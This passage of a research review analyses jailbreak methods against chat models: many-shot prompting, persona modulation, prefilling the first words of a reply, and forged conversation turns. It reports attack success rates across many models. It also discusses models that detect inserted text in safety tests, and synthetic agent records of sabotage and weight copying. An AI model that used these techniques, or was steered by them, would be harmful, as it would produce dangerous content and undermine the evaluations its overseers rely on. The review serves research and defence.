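The sanitisation column bears on the question of character. The examples had the same content and nearly the same length as before, but without the real role markers they almost stopped working on harmful questions. One explanation is that it matters whether the model takes the answers to be its own. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect a duller one, that so small a model can't make sense of unfamiliar labels, and they expect larger models to be less hampered. Claude 2.0's indifference to relabelling supports them. The insults survived sanitisation much better, perhaps because a rude tone is easy to pick up whoever is speaking.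 (The second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, put that figure at 54% instead of 73%, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

Another experiment added a "user" or "assistant" direction to the model's internal activations to mark more clearly who had written each part of the text. Weak versions didn't stop the jailbreak, while strong ones disrupted both the jailbreak and the model's normal use of the context.

### Rates on newer models

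Other training methods have been less successful. Chen and colleagues tested two that train a model to stay safe over several turns of conversation. On HarmBench questions, the success rate of many-shot prompts against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5% to 28% with one method and 25% with the other. The more effective method also made the model refuse 28% of the harmless prompts in one test, up from 9%.

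Larger models did better without any added defence. With 32 examples, the rate was about 10% for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, it was 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China. The 63.5% rate for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret because the paper reports it for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.

These rates are well below the 31% that Claude 2.0 reached on HarmBench with 128 examples, though the studies used different judges and different example answers. They suggest that developers have made the attack much less effective, as a large rise in C would, but it still succeeded more often when the prompt contained more examples. The models with the lower rates date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures can't be applied to the models that have since replaced them.

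### Harmful content or sheer length?

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might weaken refusal. Kim, Lee and colleagues set out to separate the two. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested several Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. (Ackerman and Panickssery had calculated that their fine-tuned model would give way on set 1 after roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they thought was four times what the model could read. Llama 3.1 8B can in fact read that much.)

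They chose 50 harmful questions that models refused when asked directly, and then changed one property of the preceding text at a time:

- **Number of examples.** They filled the same space with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Success depended mainly on the number of tokens.
- **Topic.** Varied examples had no consistent advantage over examples from a single topic, contrary to the 2024 result.
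- **Harmfulness.** Harmless questions with harmless answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models.
- **Meaning.** On the Llama 3.1 models, continuous prose and even meaningless placeholder text matched or beat the harmful examples.

Taken at face value, the last finding is hard to explain with either the character reading or the pattern reading, because placeholder text implies no speaker and contains no compliant answers to imitate. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor.

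Their design doesn't support such a general conclusion. Every prompt in these comparisons also contained an instruction that gave the model a malicious role, so the filler didn't have to establish a character. The results do show that a long stretch of almost any text can make a model more likely to follow such an instruction. When Kim and colleagues used a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. With the malicious instruction, success rose, fell and then rose again near the limit, unlike the smooth curves of 2024.

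Two of the earlier experiments are rough controls for length, and neither included a malicious role. Claude 2.0 complied after varied examples but not after similar numbers of discrimination examples. Llama 3.1 8B gave inappropriate replies to 44% of the questions in set 1 when the examples used real role markers, and to 1% when they used made-up labels. Length alone can't explain these results, because the effect disappeared or nearly disappeared while the prompts stayed long.

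Content also mattered when Kim and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which complied more after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as the 2024 study would predict. The post-trained version complied more after harmless examples. A plausible reason is that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot prompts. The model may then treat a long series of harmful questions as an attack and refuse, while harmless filler doesn't trigger this response.

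Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, which developers may well have used in safety training, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that harmful examples may work only when the model hasn't been trained on similar ones. A test could omit the malicious instruction and compare newly written harmful examples, familiar harmful examples and harmless text of equal length.

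## Experiments that assign the model a persona

A many-shot prompt contains examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, sometimes hundreds of them, whereas a persona instruction only describes somebody. If a user tells the polite shop clerk to be a man who lost patience with customers years ago, the prompt contains no rude answer to copy. The model has to work out how he would answer from what it learned about such people in training. Copying by attention heads alone therefore can't explain a successful persona jailbreak. But post-training teaches chat models to follow instructions, and an instruction to be rude may produce rudeness without any inference about a person.

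### Personas written by GPT-4

Internet users were already writing such personas by hand and sharing them on public forums when Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, automated the work. They had GPT-4 pick personas likely to go along with a given request and write the instructions for adopting them. They then gave these instructions to GPT-4 itself, to Claude 2 and to Vicuna-33B, an open model. (Lu and colleagues reused the instructions in 2026 while measuring activations inside the network.)

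The test covered 43 categories of content that AI companies prohibit, with one question for each. Each question was asked with five personas, three versions of the instruction per persona and three replies per version, for 45 replies per category and 1,935 per model. GPT-4 also judged the replies. With a persona, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.5% in GPT-4, from 1.4% to 61.0% in Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.9% in Vicuna. The instructions thus also worked on models that hadn't helped write them. The ranking of the models is less reliable, because Claude 2 didn't accept system prompts and received the persona in the user's message instead.

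Shah and colleagues checked the judge against 300 replies they had labelled themselves. Of the replies it flagged as harmful, 91% were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful replies. If the same error rates held for GPT-4's replies with a persona, about 59% of those replies would be harmful, rather than the measured 42%.

Averaged over the three models, the rate ranged from 96% for promoting xenophobia to 0% for promoting cannibalism. Sexism and disinformation were both above 80%, while malware was at 10% and theft at 3%. Most of the categories near the top are attitudes a person can voice, and several near the bottom are acts that take some know-how. Insider trading (71%) and human trafficking (64%) don't fit this pattern. Each category also had only one question, so an oddly worded question could decide a category's rate.

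The questions were also mild, because GPT-4's safeguards kept it from writing explicit ones. One asked the model to describe the roles of men and women in society. A chat model has no reason to refuse that, so the baseline of 0.23% must include many ordinary, harmless answers. The 185-fold increase in GPT-4 therefore mostly measures how much a persona changed what the model said, and is a poor measure of how often the persona overcame a refusal.

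Mild questions are useful for studying characters, since any sexism in the answer has to come from the persona. But Shah and colleagues chose each persona to suit its question, so a model that was following an instruction to express a certain attitude would have produced the same result. They didn't test whether a persona picked for one category also complied with questions from the others, which would have shown whether its behaviour went beyond its description.

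### How well models play bad people

A persona can only work as well as the model can play it. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave leading chat models 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, with a profile and a scene for each. Another model scored the portrayals and deducted points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often wrote plain aggression where the part called for scheming.

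Yi and colleagues attribute the lower scores for playing villains to safety training, and scores did drop the most in models with strong safety training. If they are right, a persona doesn't fully replace the Assistant, whose habits still shape the performance. All the models were chat models, though, so the result doesn't rule out that villains are harder to write. Telling the model that it *was* the character, rather than that it was *playing* the character, made almost no difference (2.61 against 2.60 for villains).

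### Separating the persona from the rest of the prompt

Besides the persona, a persona prompt usually contains other parts, such as a pretext for the request, a story where nobody gets hurt, or an order to stay in the role and answer. Each of these could raise compliance even if the model is still speaking as the ordinary Assistant, who might now believe, for instance, that a security researcher needs the answer. To separate the effects of the persona and the other parts, an experimenter has to send the same requests with every combination of them, including the story and the orders without a persona.

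Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran most of this control in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play prompts, each with a professional role for the model, a scenario around the request, and a closing part with a task, rules and instructions for the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests with three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the share of replies that model judges rated as giving harmful help.

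| Other text around the request | Without persona | With persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Task and rules | 26.4% | 50.9% |
| Scenario, task and rules | 65.8% | 80.2% |

On its own, the persona added about 4 percentage points. The scenario and rules together added 52 points without a persona, so most of the full prompt's effect doesn't depend on one. But the persona added 31 points when combined with the scenario, about 25 with the rules and 14 with both.

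In the simple mixture account, independent evidence about the speaker multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else the prompt contains. Here the persona multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.3 on its own, by 4.3 alongside the scenario, by 2.9 alongside the rules and by 2.1 alongside both. Averaging over models and requests distorts such factors, so these differences don't refute the account. But the gap between 1.3 and 4.3 suggests that the persona works largely by making the rest of the prompt more effective. This is plausible because a job title is weak evidence of whether somebody will help with a crime until the scenario makes such help part of the job.

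The experiment does not separate all of the confounds. The scenario supplies both a pretext and an imagined setting, and the persona text includes the professional's current assignment, which is also a pretext. The closing part combines orders to comply, formatting instructions, and a cue for starting the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues also used respectable professions, whereas Shah and colleagues looked for personas willing to comply. A persona of that kind might have a larger effect on its own.

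### Personas that aren't chosen to comply

The 4-point increase from a professional role is the best available estimate of the effect of a fairly harmless persona alone. Broader tests have had mixed results. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open ones. The characters ranged from Michael Scott, the hapless manager in *The Office*, to the vampire Lestat. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona refused unsafe questions less often than models without one, but refused harmless questions more often.

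The higher compliance may partly come from the scoring, which counted every reply without an explicit refusal as compliance. For example, when a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott was asked about shooting a politician, it talked about exposing the politician's failings instead, a confused but harmless reply that counts as compliance.

Assigning a persona doesn't reliably make a model more compliant. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which examined unnecessary refusals, reports that the refusal rate depends heavily on the task. Models with personas refused to judge whether a text was offensive 14.7% of the time on average, with rates for different models between 0% and 87%. When the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, the average was only 1.4%.

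### How quickly an assigned persona fades

Personas assigned by a single instruction at the start of a conversation tend to fade, even though the instruction remains in the context. This suggests that an established character does not strongly control what follows.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early measurement of how well chatbots keep following a system prompt during a conversation. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. The 100 prompts included characters, languages and answer formats. To test a given round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored how well the reply followed the original instruction. Llama 2 70B chat and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Llama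 also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could pick up only from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspect that the model pays less attention to the instruction as the conversation grows. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply between turns but stayed almost level within each turn. This shows that the two declines occur together, but not that one causes the other.

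Luz de Araujo and colleagues followed their eight characters for more than 100 rounds and found that how quickly a character faded depended on the conversation. When users asked for help with ordinary tasks, the replies were significantly less in character from round 7 and never recovered. When users interviewed the character about its life, a significant decline appeared only in the last rounds. A question about the character's childhood makes the model write more text in that character, while a request for a shortbread recipe does not. The results fit a prediction that follows from the LessWrong essay on role-playing: a seeded character needs a continuing supply of text in that character to persist.

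As the personas faded, the models went back to behaving as they did without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one fell by 41% over the full conversation. Personas faded less in larger models, but they faded significantly even in the largest. None of the conversations came close to exceeding a model's context window.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that the models refused more unsafe questions at every later point tested than at the start, and that their refusal rates moved towards those of models without a persona. In the interviews, refusals rose well before the replies fell out of character, which suggests that a model can keep a character's voice while becoming less likely to comply. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the interview questions kept prompting the character and the safety questions didn't. But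 a model can refuse while staying in character, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when, after 102 rounds as the sardonic teenager Juno MacGuff, it refused to give out Minnie Mouse's home address.

Personas also fade in newer models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four model judges rated how strongly the latest messages showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. It dropped about 8 points between turns 4 and 8, then roughly 2.4 points every four turns.

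Repeating the full persona description during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and the final score was still only about 13. The decline slowed by 87% when a separate model instead compared the student's recent messages with the earlier ones and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had faded. Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after a single reply, so a reminder that stayed in the context might work better.

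*Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a random process that stays within bounds, which would mean that a persona weakens to some level and then fluctuates around it instead of declining steadily. Leins and colleagues saw no levelling off by turn 28, but they point out that the two studies measured different things and that conversations about a task may keep reinforcing the model's goal.

The default Assistant persona can change too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best, at different points in a long, real coding session. Compared with meaningless filler of the same length, the real session made 17 of the models answer noticeably less like their usual selves, for example by naming a favourite when they would normally say they have no preferences. The change was often complete by the earliest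 point tested. Unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the change doesn't depend on one particular session. Ding and colleagues measured the models' manner and how well they followed format instructions, but not refusals, so the models may have been as safe as before.

A persona could also appear to survive under one test but not under another. According to Leins and colleagues, models can keep giving answers that fit the persona when asked about it directly, while losing it in their spontaneous behaviour. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes the opposite in AI agents that stay active over many sessions and tasks. The conversation continues normally, but an agent asked who is speaking may name the underlying model or software instead of the persona.

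Fading gives little protection against a jailbreak that needs only one reply. Shah and colleagues describe persona modulation as a way to open an unrestricted chat mode for multi-step tasks, but they report success rates only for the first reply to each question. The fading experiments filled the conversation with interviews, everyday tasks and small talk. A persona that had already complied with several harmful requests might last longer, because its own replies would remain in the context and work as examples.

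## Experiments that write the first words of the reply

A model with an assigned persona still writes the first words of its reply, so it can refuse, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did while playing Juno MacGuff. Prefilling removes that opportunity by starting the reply with words that agree to the request or begin to answer it.

### The choice the model never makes

A chat model has no separate step in which it decides whether to help. It refuses by writing a refusal, one token at a time, and the first few tokens largely settle what kind of reply it will be. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) describes what a prefill changes. Normally the model draws the first token of its reply from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. If an attacker fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ, the first token that the model draws for itself comes from

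P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ).

Post-training makes refusal words very probable immediately after a harmful request. When the first words of the reply are prefilled, the model starts generating after text that implies it has agreed, where refusal words are less probable.

Suppose a model opens 999 out of 1,000 replies to a harmful request with a refusal and the other with agreement, and gives the harmful answer 80% of the time once a reply has opened with agreement. A prefill that agrees to the request would then raise the rate of harmful answers from 0.08% to 80%. A safety test that lets the model write its own openings would find very few harmful answers.

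The chat template doesn't show the model that someone else wrote the prefilled words. *J-Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to restore refusal after a prefill, also tracks the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn. This token comes before the prefilled words, so the template labels them as the Assistant's.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

The invented model has learned to refuse only at the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argued that real chat models were much like this, and called the problem shallow safety alignment. The paper compared the base and chat versions of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

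The chat version of Llama opened 96% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues then started the replies of base models, which had not been trained to refuse, with refusal phrases. The share of requests that drew harmful replies from the base version of Llama fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. For Gemma, it fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

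The base models had not been trained to play a safe Assistant. They refused because they were continuing a text that began with a refusal, just as a base model keeps writing rude lines for a shop clerk who has been rude so far. Prefilling can therefore make a model refuse as well as comply, and a developer could make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to open its replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

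To check whether training had done this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same requests and measured, at each token, how far each chat model's probabilities for the next token differed from its base model's. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

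They blame the training data. People who write sample replies don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a bad opening that it could learn to recover from.

Qi and colleagues then prefilled the chat version of Llama with the first tokens of the harmful answers. They did the same with a copy they had trained to recover from such openings.

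| Prefilled tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR, original chat model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| ASR, after recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Without a prefill, the original model almost never gave a harmful reply, so five tokens produced about three quarters of the effect of forty. The bypass reading predicts this, because the later tokens come after the point where the model would normally refuse. The mixture account can also explain it, if five tokens of a harmful answer are enough to establish who is speaking. The rate also had limited room to rise, since even the base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to only 69% of the requests.

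Another experiment tested the importance of the first tokens more directly. Fine-tuning the chat version of Llama on 100 harmful questions and answers raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the original model's token probabilities, applied strongly to the first five tokens and weakly after that. The rate then rose only to 4.6%. Protecting the openings preserved most of the model's refusals, even though the rest of each reply could change fairly freely.

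### Training a model to recover

The recovery training used 256 examples that each paired a harmful request with the beginning of a harmful answer, which broke off and turned into a refusal. Half the time the harmful beginning was empty, and otherwise it was between 1 and 100 tokens long. To preserve the model's other abilities, the rest of the training data consisted of ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers. Those abilities declined only slightly, and the model's win rate in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

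The test was fairly easy, since it used the same sort of prefill as the training and stayed well within the trained lengths. It still shows that a prefilled opening doesn't have to determine the rest of the reply. Qi and colleagues point out that the training examples aren't coherent as natural language, so the model was learning to break with the preceding text in a way that would have been rare in its earlier training data.

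The same training also helped against optimised strings of near-gibberish, which Marks and colleagues explain as another way to make the reply open with agreement. On the same 330 requests, their success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. If the strings worked only through the opening, a model that recovers from nearly all bad openings should have resisted them better than that. The strings stay in the context while the model writes, so they may also make recovery less likely.

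Later training methods have had mixed results. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports on one that wasn't designed to counter prefilling. With 5 to 25 prefilled tokens, it cut the average attack success rate across five open models from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models ended up at 5.5% or less, so the other two must have averaged about 46% or more. The paper acknowledges that some models may need training aimed at prefills.

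Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, took another approach, which they call "Answer-Then-Check". They trained models on about 80,000 examples to briefly summarise the answer they would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then write the reply the user sees. The idea is that a disguised request is easier to recognise as harmful once the model has sketched an answer to it.

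Cao and colleagues then tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a prefill. Its average safety score, the share of replies that a judge rated safe, fell from 96.3% to 92.7%. The share of unsafe replies therefore doubled, from 3.7% to 7.4%, though they describe the change in the safety score as a fall of only 3.68%. In the worst case, where an automated attack had already rewritten the requests, the safety score fell from 89.8% to 78.3%.

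The prefill in this test filled in the planning section with an empty summary, so the model had nothing to check. The result shows that the model could usually still refuse without its plan. It can't be compared with the figures of Qi and colleagues, because their prefills committed the model to a harmful answer and this one didn't begin one.

### The same words in two places

Prefilled text might work because of its content or its position. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations separately in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a large study from Huawei. They put the same text, which treated the harmful request as acceptable, either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply, so that only its position relative to the role markers changed.

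Across 32 open models, placing text at the end of the user's message raised the average success rate by 5.0 percentage points when the models answered directly and by 2.8 points when they reasoned first. Placing the same text at the start of the reply raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. The words alone therefore had little effect. When they were in the user's message, the model still wrote the start of its own reply, and it usually refused.

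This fits the bypass reading, but a character account can also explain it. A model that infers who is speaking from the speaker's own words should give the text more weight when it appears in the Assistant's turn.

When Li and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of reasoning models, the models still had to begin their answers themselves and could refuse at that point. In nine such models, on one set of requests, the judge found harmful content in 26% of the reasoning but only 17% of the answers, so some models must have followed the prefill in their reasoning and then given a safe answer. On another set, the success rate of prefilling against the open model GPT-OSS-120B was 35% without reasoning and 0% with it. Across all the models, however, reasoning reduced the success rate of the strongest prefills by an average of only 5.8 percentage points.

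Commercial models varied even more. The table gives the success rates on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Model | No prefill | With prefill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most informative of the models that resisted, because Anthropic's interface officially supported prefilling for it. Li and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the text in the same message format, but OpenAI's interface may have treated it as a finished earlier message that the model didn't have to continue. A separate safety system, which returned error messages, helped protect Grok.

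Shallow alignment is therefore not inherent to chat models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could refuse even after someone else had written the start of its reply, while the Gemini 3 models mostly did not refuse. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Gemini 3 models are also highly capable.

### Whether a model can tell that it didn't write the text

A model might resist a prefill because it detects that it didn't write the words. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in June 2026 in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute. They were mainly concerned about safety tests, many of which insert text into a model's output to see what it does next. A model could behave well in these tests only because it detects the inserted text.

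Harmful requests are a poor way to study this, because a model may refuse to continue simply because the text is harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those on which the model being tested chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652 questions.

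Wang and colleagues then inserted text that argued for one of the options. The tested model had usually written this text on instruction. It formed the start of the reasoning, the first 25 words or so of the answer, or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. Detection was whether the model, when asked afterwards and made to answer without reasoning, said that somebody had inserted some of its text. Resistance was whether its final answer moved away from the inserted position.

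Opus 4.5 never flagged text that it had really written. When the inserted text opposed its usual preference, the results were as follows:

| Place of the inserted text | Flagged it | Flagged it but kept to it | Abandoned it without flagging it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

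Across all models and conditions, recognising the text was almost uncorrelated with resisting it (0.08). With a prefilled answer, the form closest to the usual jailbreak, Opus 4.5 mostly kept to the position even when it later said that the words weren't its own. The question about whose words they were came after the reply, so the model may not have noticed anything until it was asked.

When Opus 4.5 did return to its usual choice, about 63% of its replies contained a phrase that suggested it had reconsidered, such as "actually" or "on reflection". In 40%, it returned to that choice without comment. In 27%, it explicitly corrected the earlier text, sometimes calling that text its own first answer.

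Wang and colleagues tested eight models this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected prefills much better than Opus, flagging 89% of the reasoning prefills and 66% of the answer prefills. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged anything and mostly went along with the inserted text.

### Style and preference

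Wang and colleagues next had other models, such as GPT-4o, reword the inserted text, changing its style but keeping its position and arguments. The rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. It had little consistent effect on resistance in any of the models.

By contrast, making the style more familiar reduced detection. When the writer had five of Opus 4.5's normal answers to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for answers. Resistance fell too, but by less.

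Whether a model resisted depended mainly on its own preference. The odds that a model would abandon the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times higher when that position opposed its usual choice than when the two matched. This held for all eight models, including the four that hardly ever detected anything. Part of the gap follows from the design, since a model has little reason to abandon a position it already prefers. But Opus 4.5 also resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate stayed the same.

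The pattern was clearer on questions with more at stake. Wang and colleagues put together 331 items about everyday morality and about traits such as a desire for power. With prefilled reasoning, resistance rose from 49% to 87% in Opus 4.5 and from 30% to 66% in Gemini 3 Flash. However, Opus's detection accuracy fell to 53%, where 50% is chance. Its replies rarely attributed the text to somebody else, and instead blamed a leading question or treated the inserted words as the model's own mistake.

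The detection rates depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. The standard question mentioned prefill attacks, and leaving that out made Opus 4.5 less accurate. Letting the model reason before answering raised its accuracy on prefilled reasoning from 72% to 96%. A warning at the start of the conversation increased detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. It also made Opus change its answer more often when nobody had inserted anything, from 1% to 12% of cases in the earlier-reply condition.

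Opus 4.5 detected some of the prefills because of their format. Anthropic's interface didn't let the researchers write in the model's hidden reasoning, so they put a visible reasoning section in the reply instead. Its explanations for flagging these prefills cited unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible section, which it rarely writes for casual questions. For prefilled answers, its explanations usually mentioned the style or claims to experiences that an AI doesn't have, such as enjoying a snack.

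### Longer tasks

Wang and colleagues also gave models 500 synthetic records of an AI agent doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights, and asked for the next step. This was one of the settings they used that were closer to real safety tests. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models rarely mentioned that the earlier actions were wrong. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48% of cases.

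Opus 4.5 correctly answered no for 88% of the records when asked whether it had produced the earlier messages. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no real examples of Opus behaving so badly, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny writing them. It may have answered no because the conduct was bad, rather than because it recognised another author.

Results were weaker on ordinary records. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 was 80% accurate at telling its own coding sessions from those of other developers' models but close to chance on everyday chats. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Some models were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. The testing software had also added hidden tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 points.

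In a more controlled test, the researchers replaced one assistant message in each of 198 conversations with text from another source and asked 14 models how suspicious it looked. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and would rate a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering.

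The experiments measured only behaviour, so they can't show what inside a model causes it to return to its usual answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies the mechanism of prefilling directly, but in open models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. The behavioural experiments were also limited to models whose interfaces allow prefilling.

### A skipped decision or a new speaker

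The results on refusal mostly support the bypass reading. A few prefilled tokens were enough to stop Llama 2 from refusing, the same words had little effect when the model could still write its own opening, and the model learned to refuse later in the reply from only 256 examples. If the prefill had replaced the Assistant with a lasting character who refuses nothing, it is hard to see why so little training would bring the Assistant back mid-sentence.

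Comparing openings that take the same position but sound like different speakers could separate the two readings, and the rewriting experiment comes close to doing this. The change of style made the Claude models much more likely to say that the words weren't theirs, but hardly affected whether they continued in the same direction. This suggests that the position mattered more than the apparent speaker. However, all the rewritten texts still sounded like an AI assistant. Wang and colleagues also tried extreme styles, such as pirate dialect, and warn that these may draw a model into role-play. A prefill written in the voice of a specific character could therefore work differently from one that simply agrees.

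The way Opus 4.5 resisted also suggests that the Assistant was still the speaker. On the moral questions, it treated the inserted words as its own mistake and corrected them. To do this, it only had to reach a different conclusion from the one the words implied, without noticing that somebody else had written them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may resist harmful prefills in the same way, but nobody has tested whether it recognises that it didn't write the text or objects to the content.

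However, a model that corrects a prefilled opinion may still comply with a harmful request. Gemini 3 Flash returned to its usual answer on 66% of the higher-stakes questions when Wang and colleagues prefilled its reasoning. When Li and colleagues prefilled its replies, it complied with 84% of the harmful requests. The two studies used different prefills and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's ability to change course on moral questions is a poor predictor of how it will handle a jailbreak.

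None of these studies included the most direct test of whether a prefill makes the model adopt a character. In that test, an experimenter would prefill the start of one harmful reply, let the model finish it, and then make an unrelated harmful request without a prefill. If the first prefill had only bypassed the model's decision about whether to refuse, the model should refuse the second request, where it writes its own first words.

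The earlier-reply condition is the closest to such a test, and its result doesn't fit the bypass reading well. Opus 4.5 wrote the whole final answer itself, so the insertion didn't skip any part of it. The model still kept to the inserted preference about two thirds of the time, even though it had consistently preferred the other option before. Text that the model treats as its own earlier words can evidently influence a decision it is free to make. But the choice was trivial, and the model might have kept to its apparent earlier answer for consistency, without taking on a different character.

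## Experiments with forged conversation turns and role markers

The earlier-reply experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 concerned trivial choices, but other researchers have forged earlier turns and then made harmful requests. A caller can write a false reply into the history, which gives the model a false record of who said what. Somebody can also imitate another speaker inside ordinary text, such as a user's message or a web page, so that the model attributes the text to the wrong speaker even though the record is correct.

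### False replies in the history

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, tested the first method at Microsoft and called it the Context Compliance Attack. They sent a conversation history with an invented reply, in which the assistant had already discussed a sensitive subject and offered to say more, followed by a user message accepting the offer. They attribute the vulnerability to a design choice in many interfaces, which accept the caller's version of the conversation without checking it.

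The experiment tested 18 models on 11 tasks, which ranged from writing a foul-mouthed rant about inflation to giving instructions for a bomb. Each model got five attempts per task, and the attack counted as successful if at least one reply was harmful. Only the two Llama 2 models produced no harmful replies. Both Llama 3.1 models produced them on all 11 tasks, and OpenAI's o1 did so on six.

Counting an attack as successful if any of five attempts works can make a model look more vulnerable than it is. A model that complies one time in five would fail this test 67% of the time. But most tasks succeeded on the first attempt, so the rule probably didn't change the results much. The lack of rates for the same requests without the forged reply is a more serious problem. Some models may write a rant about inflation for anyone who asks, so the results don't show how much the forged reply added.

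Qi and colleagues got harmful replies from the 7B chat version of Llama 2 42% of the time by prefilling five tokens, but the same model resisted forged turns on all 11 tasks here. The bypass reading predicts this difference, because after a forged turn the model still writes its own first words and can refuse. It doesn't predict the results for the newer models, which also wrote their own first words but complied.

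*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) compared sending four open models the same content as alternating conversation turns and as a single message. The models gave fully harmful replies for 90% of requests when the content was sent as turns and 29% when it was sent as a single message, though the researchers had selected conversations that worked as turns.

Russinovich and Salem also noticed that a model that had complied on one subject seemed more likely to reveal related details afterwards. This could indicate a lasting change of character, but they give no figures. The context by then also contained a real compliant reply, which the model could have followed as an example.

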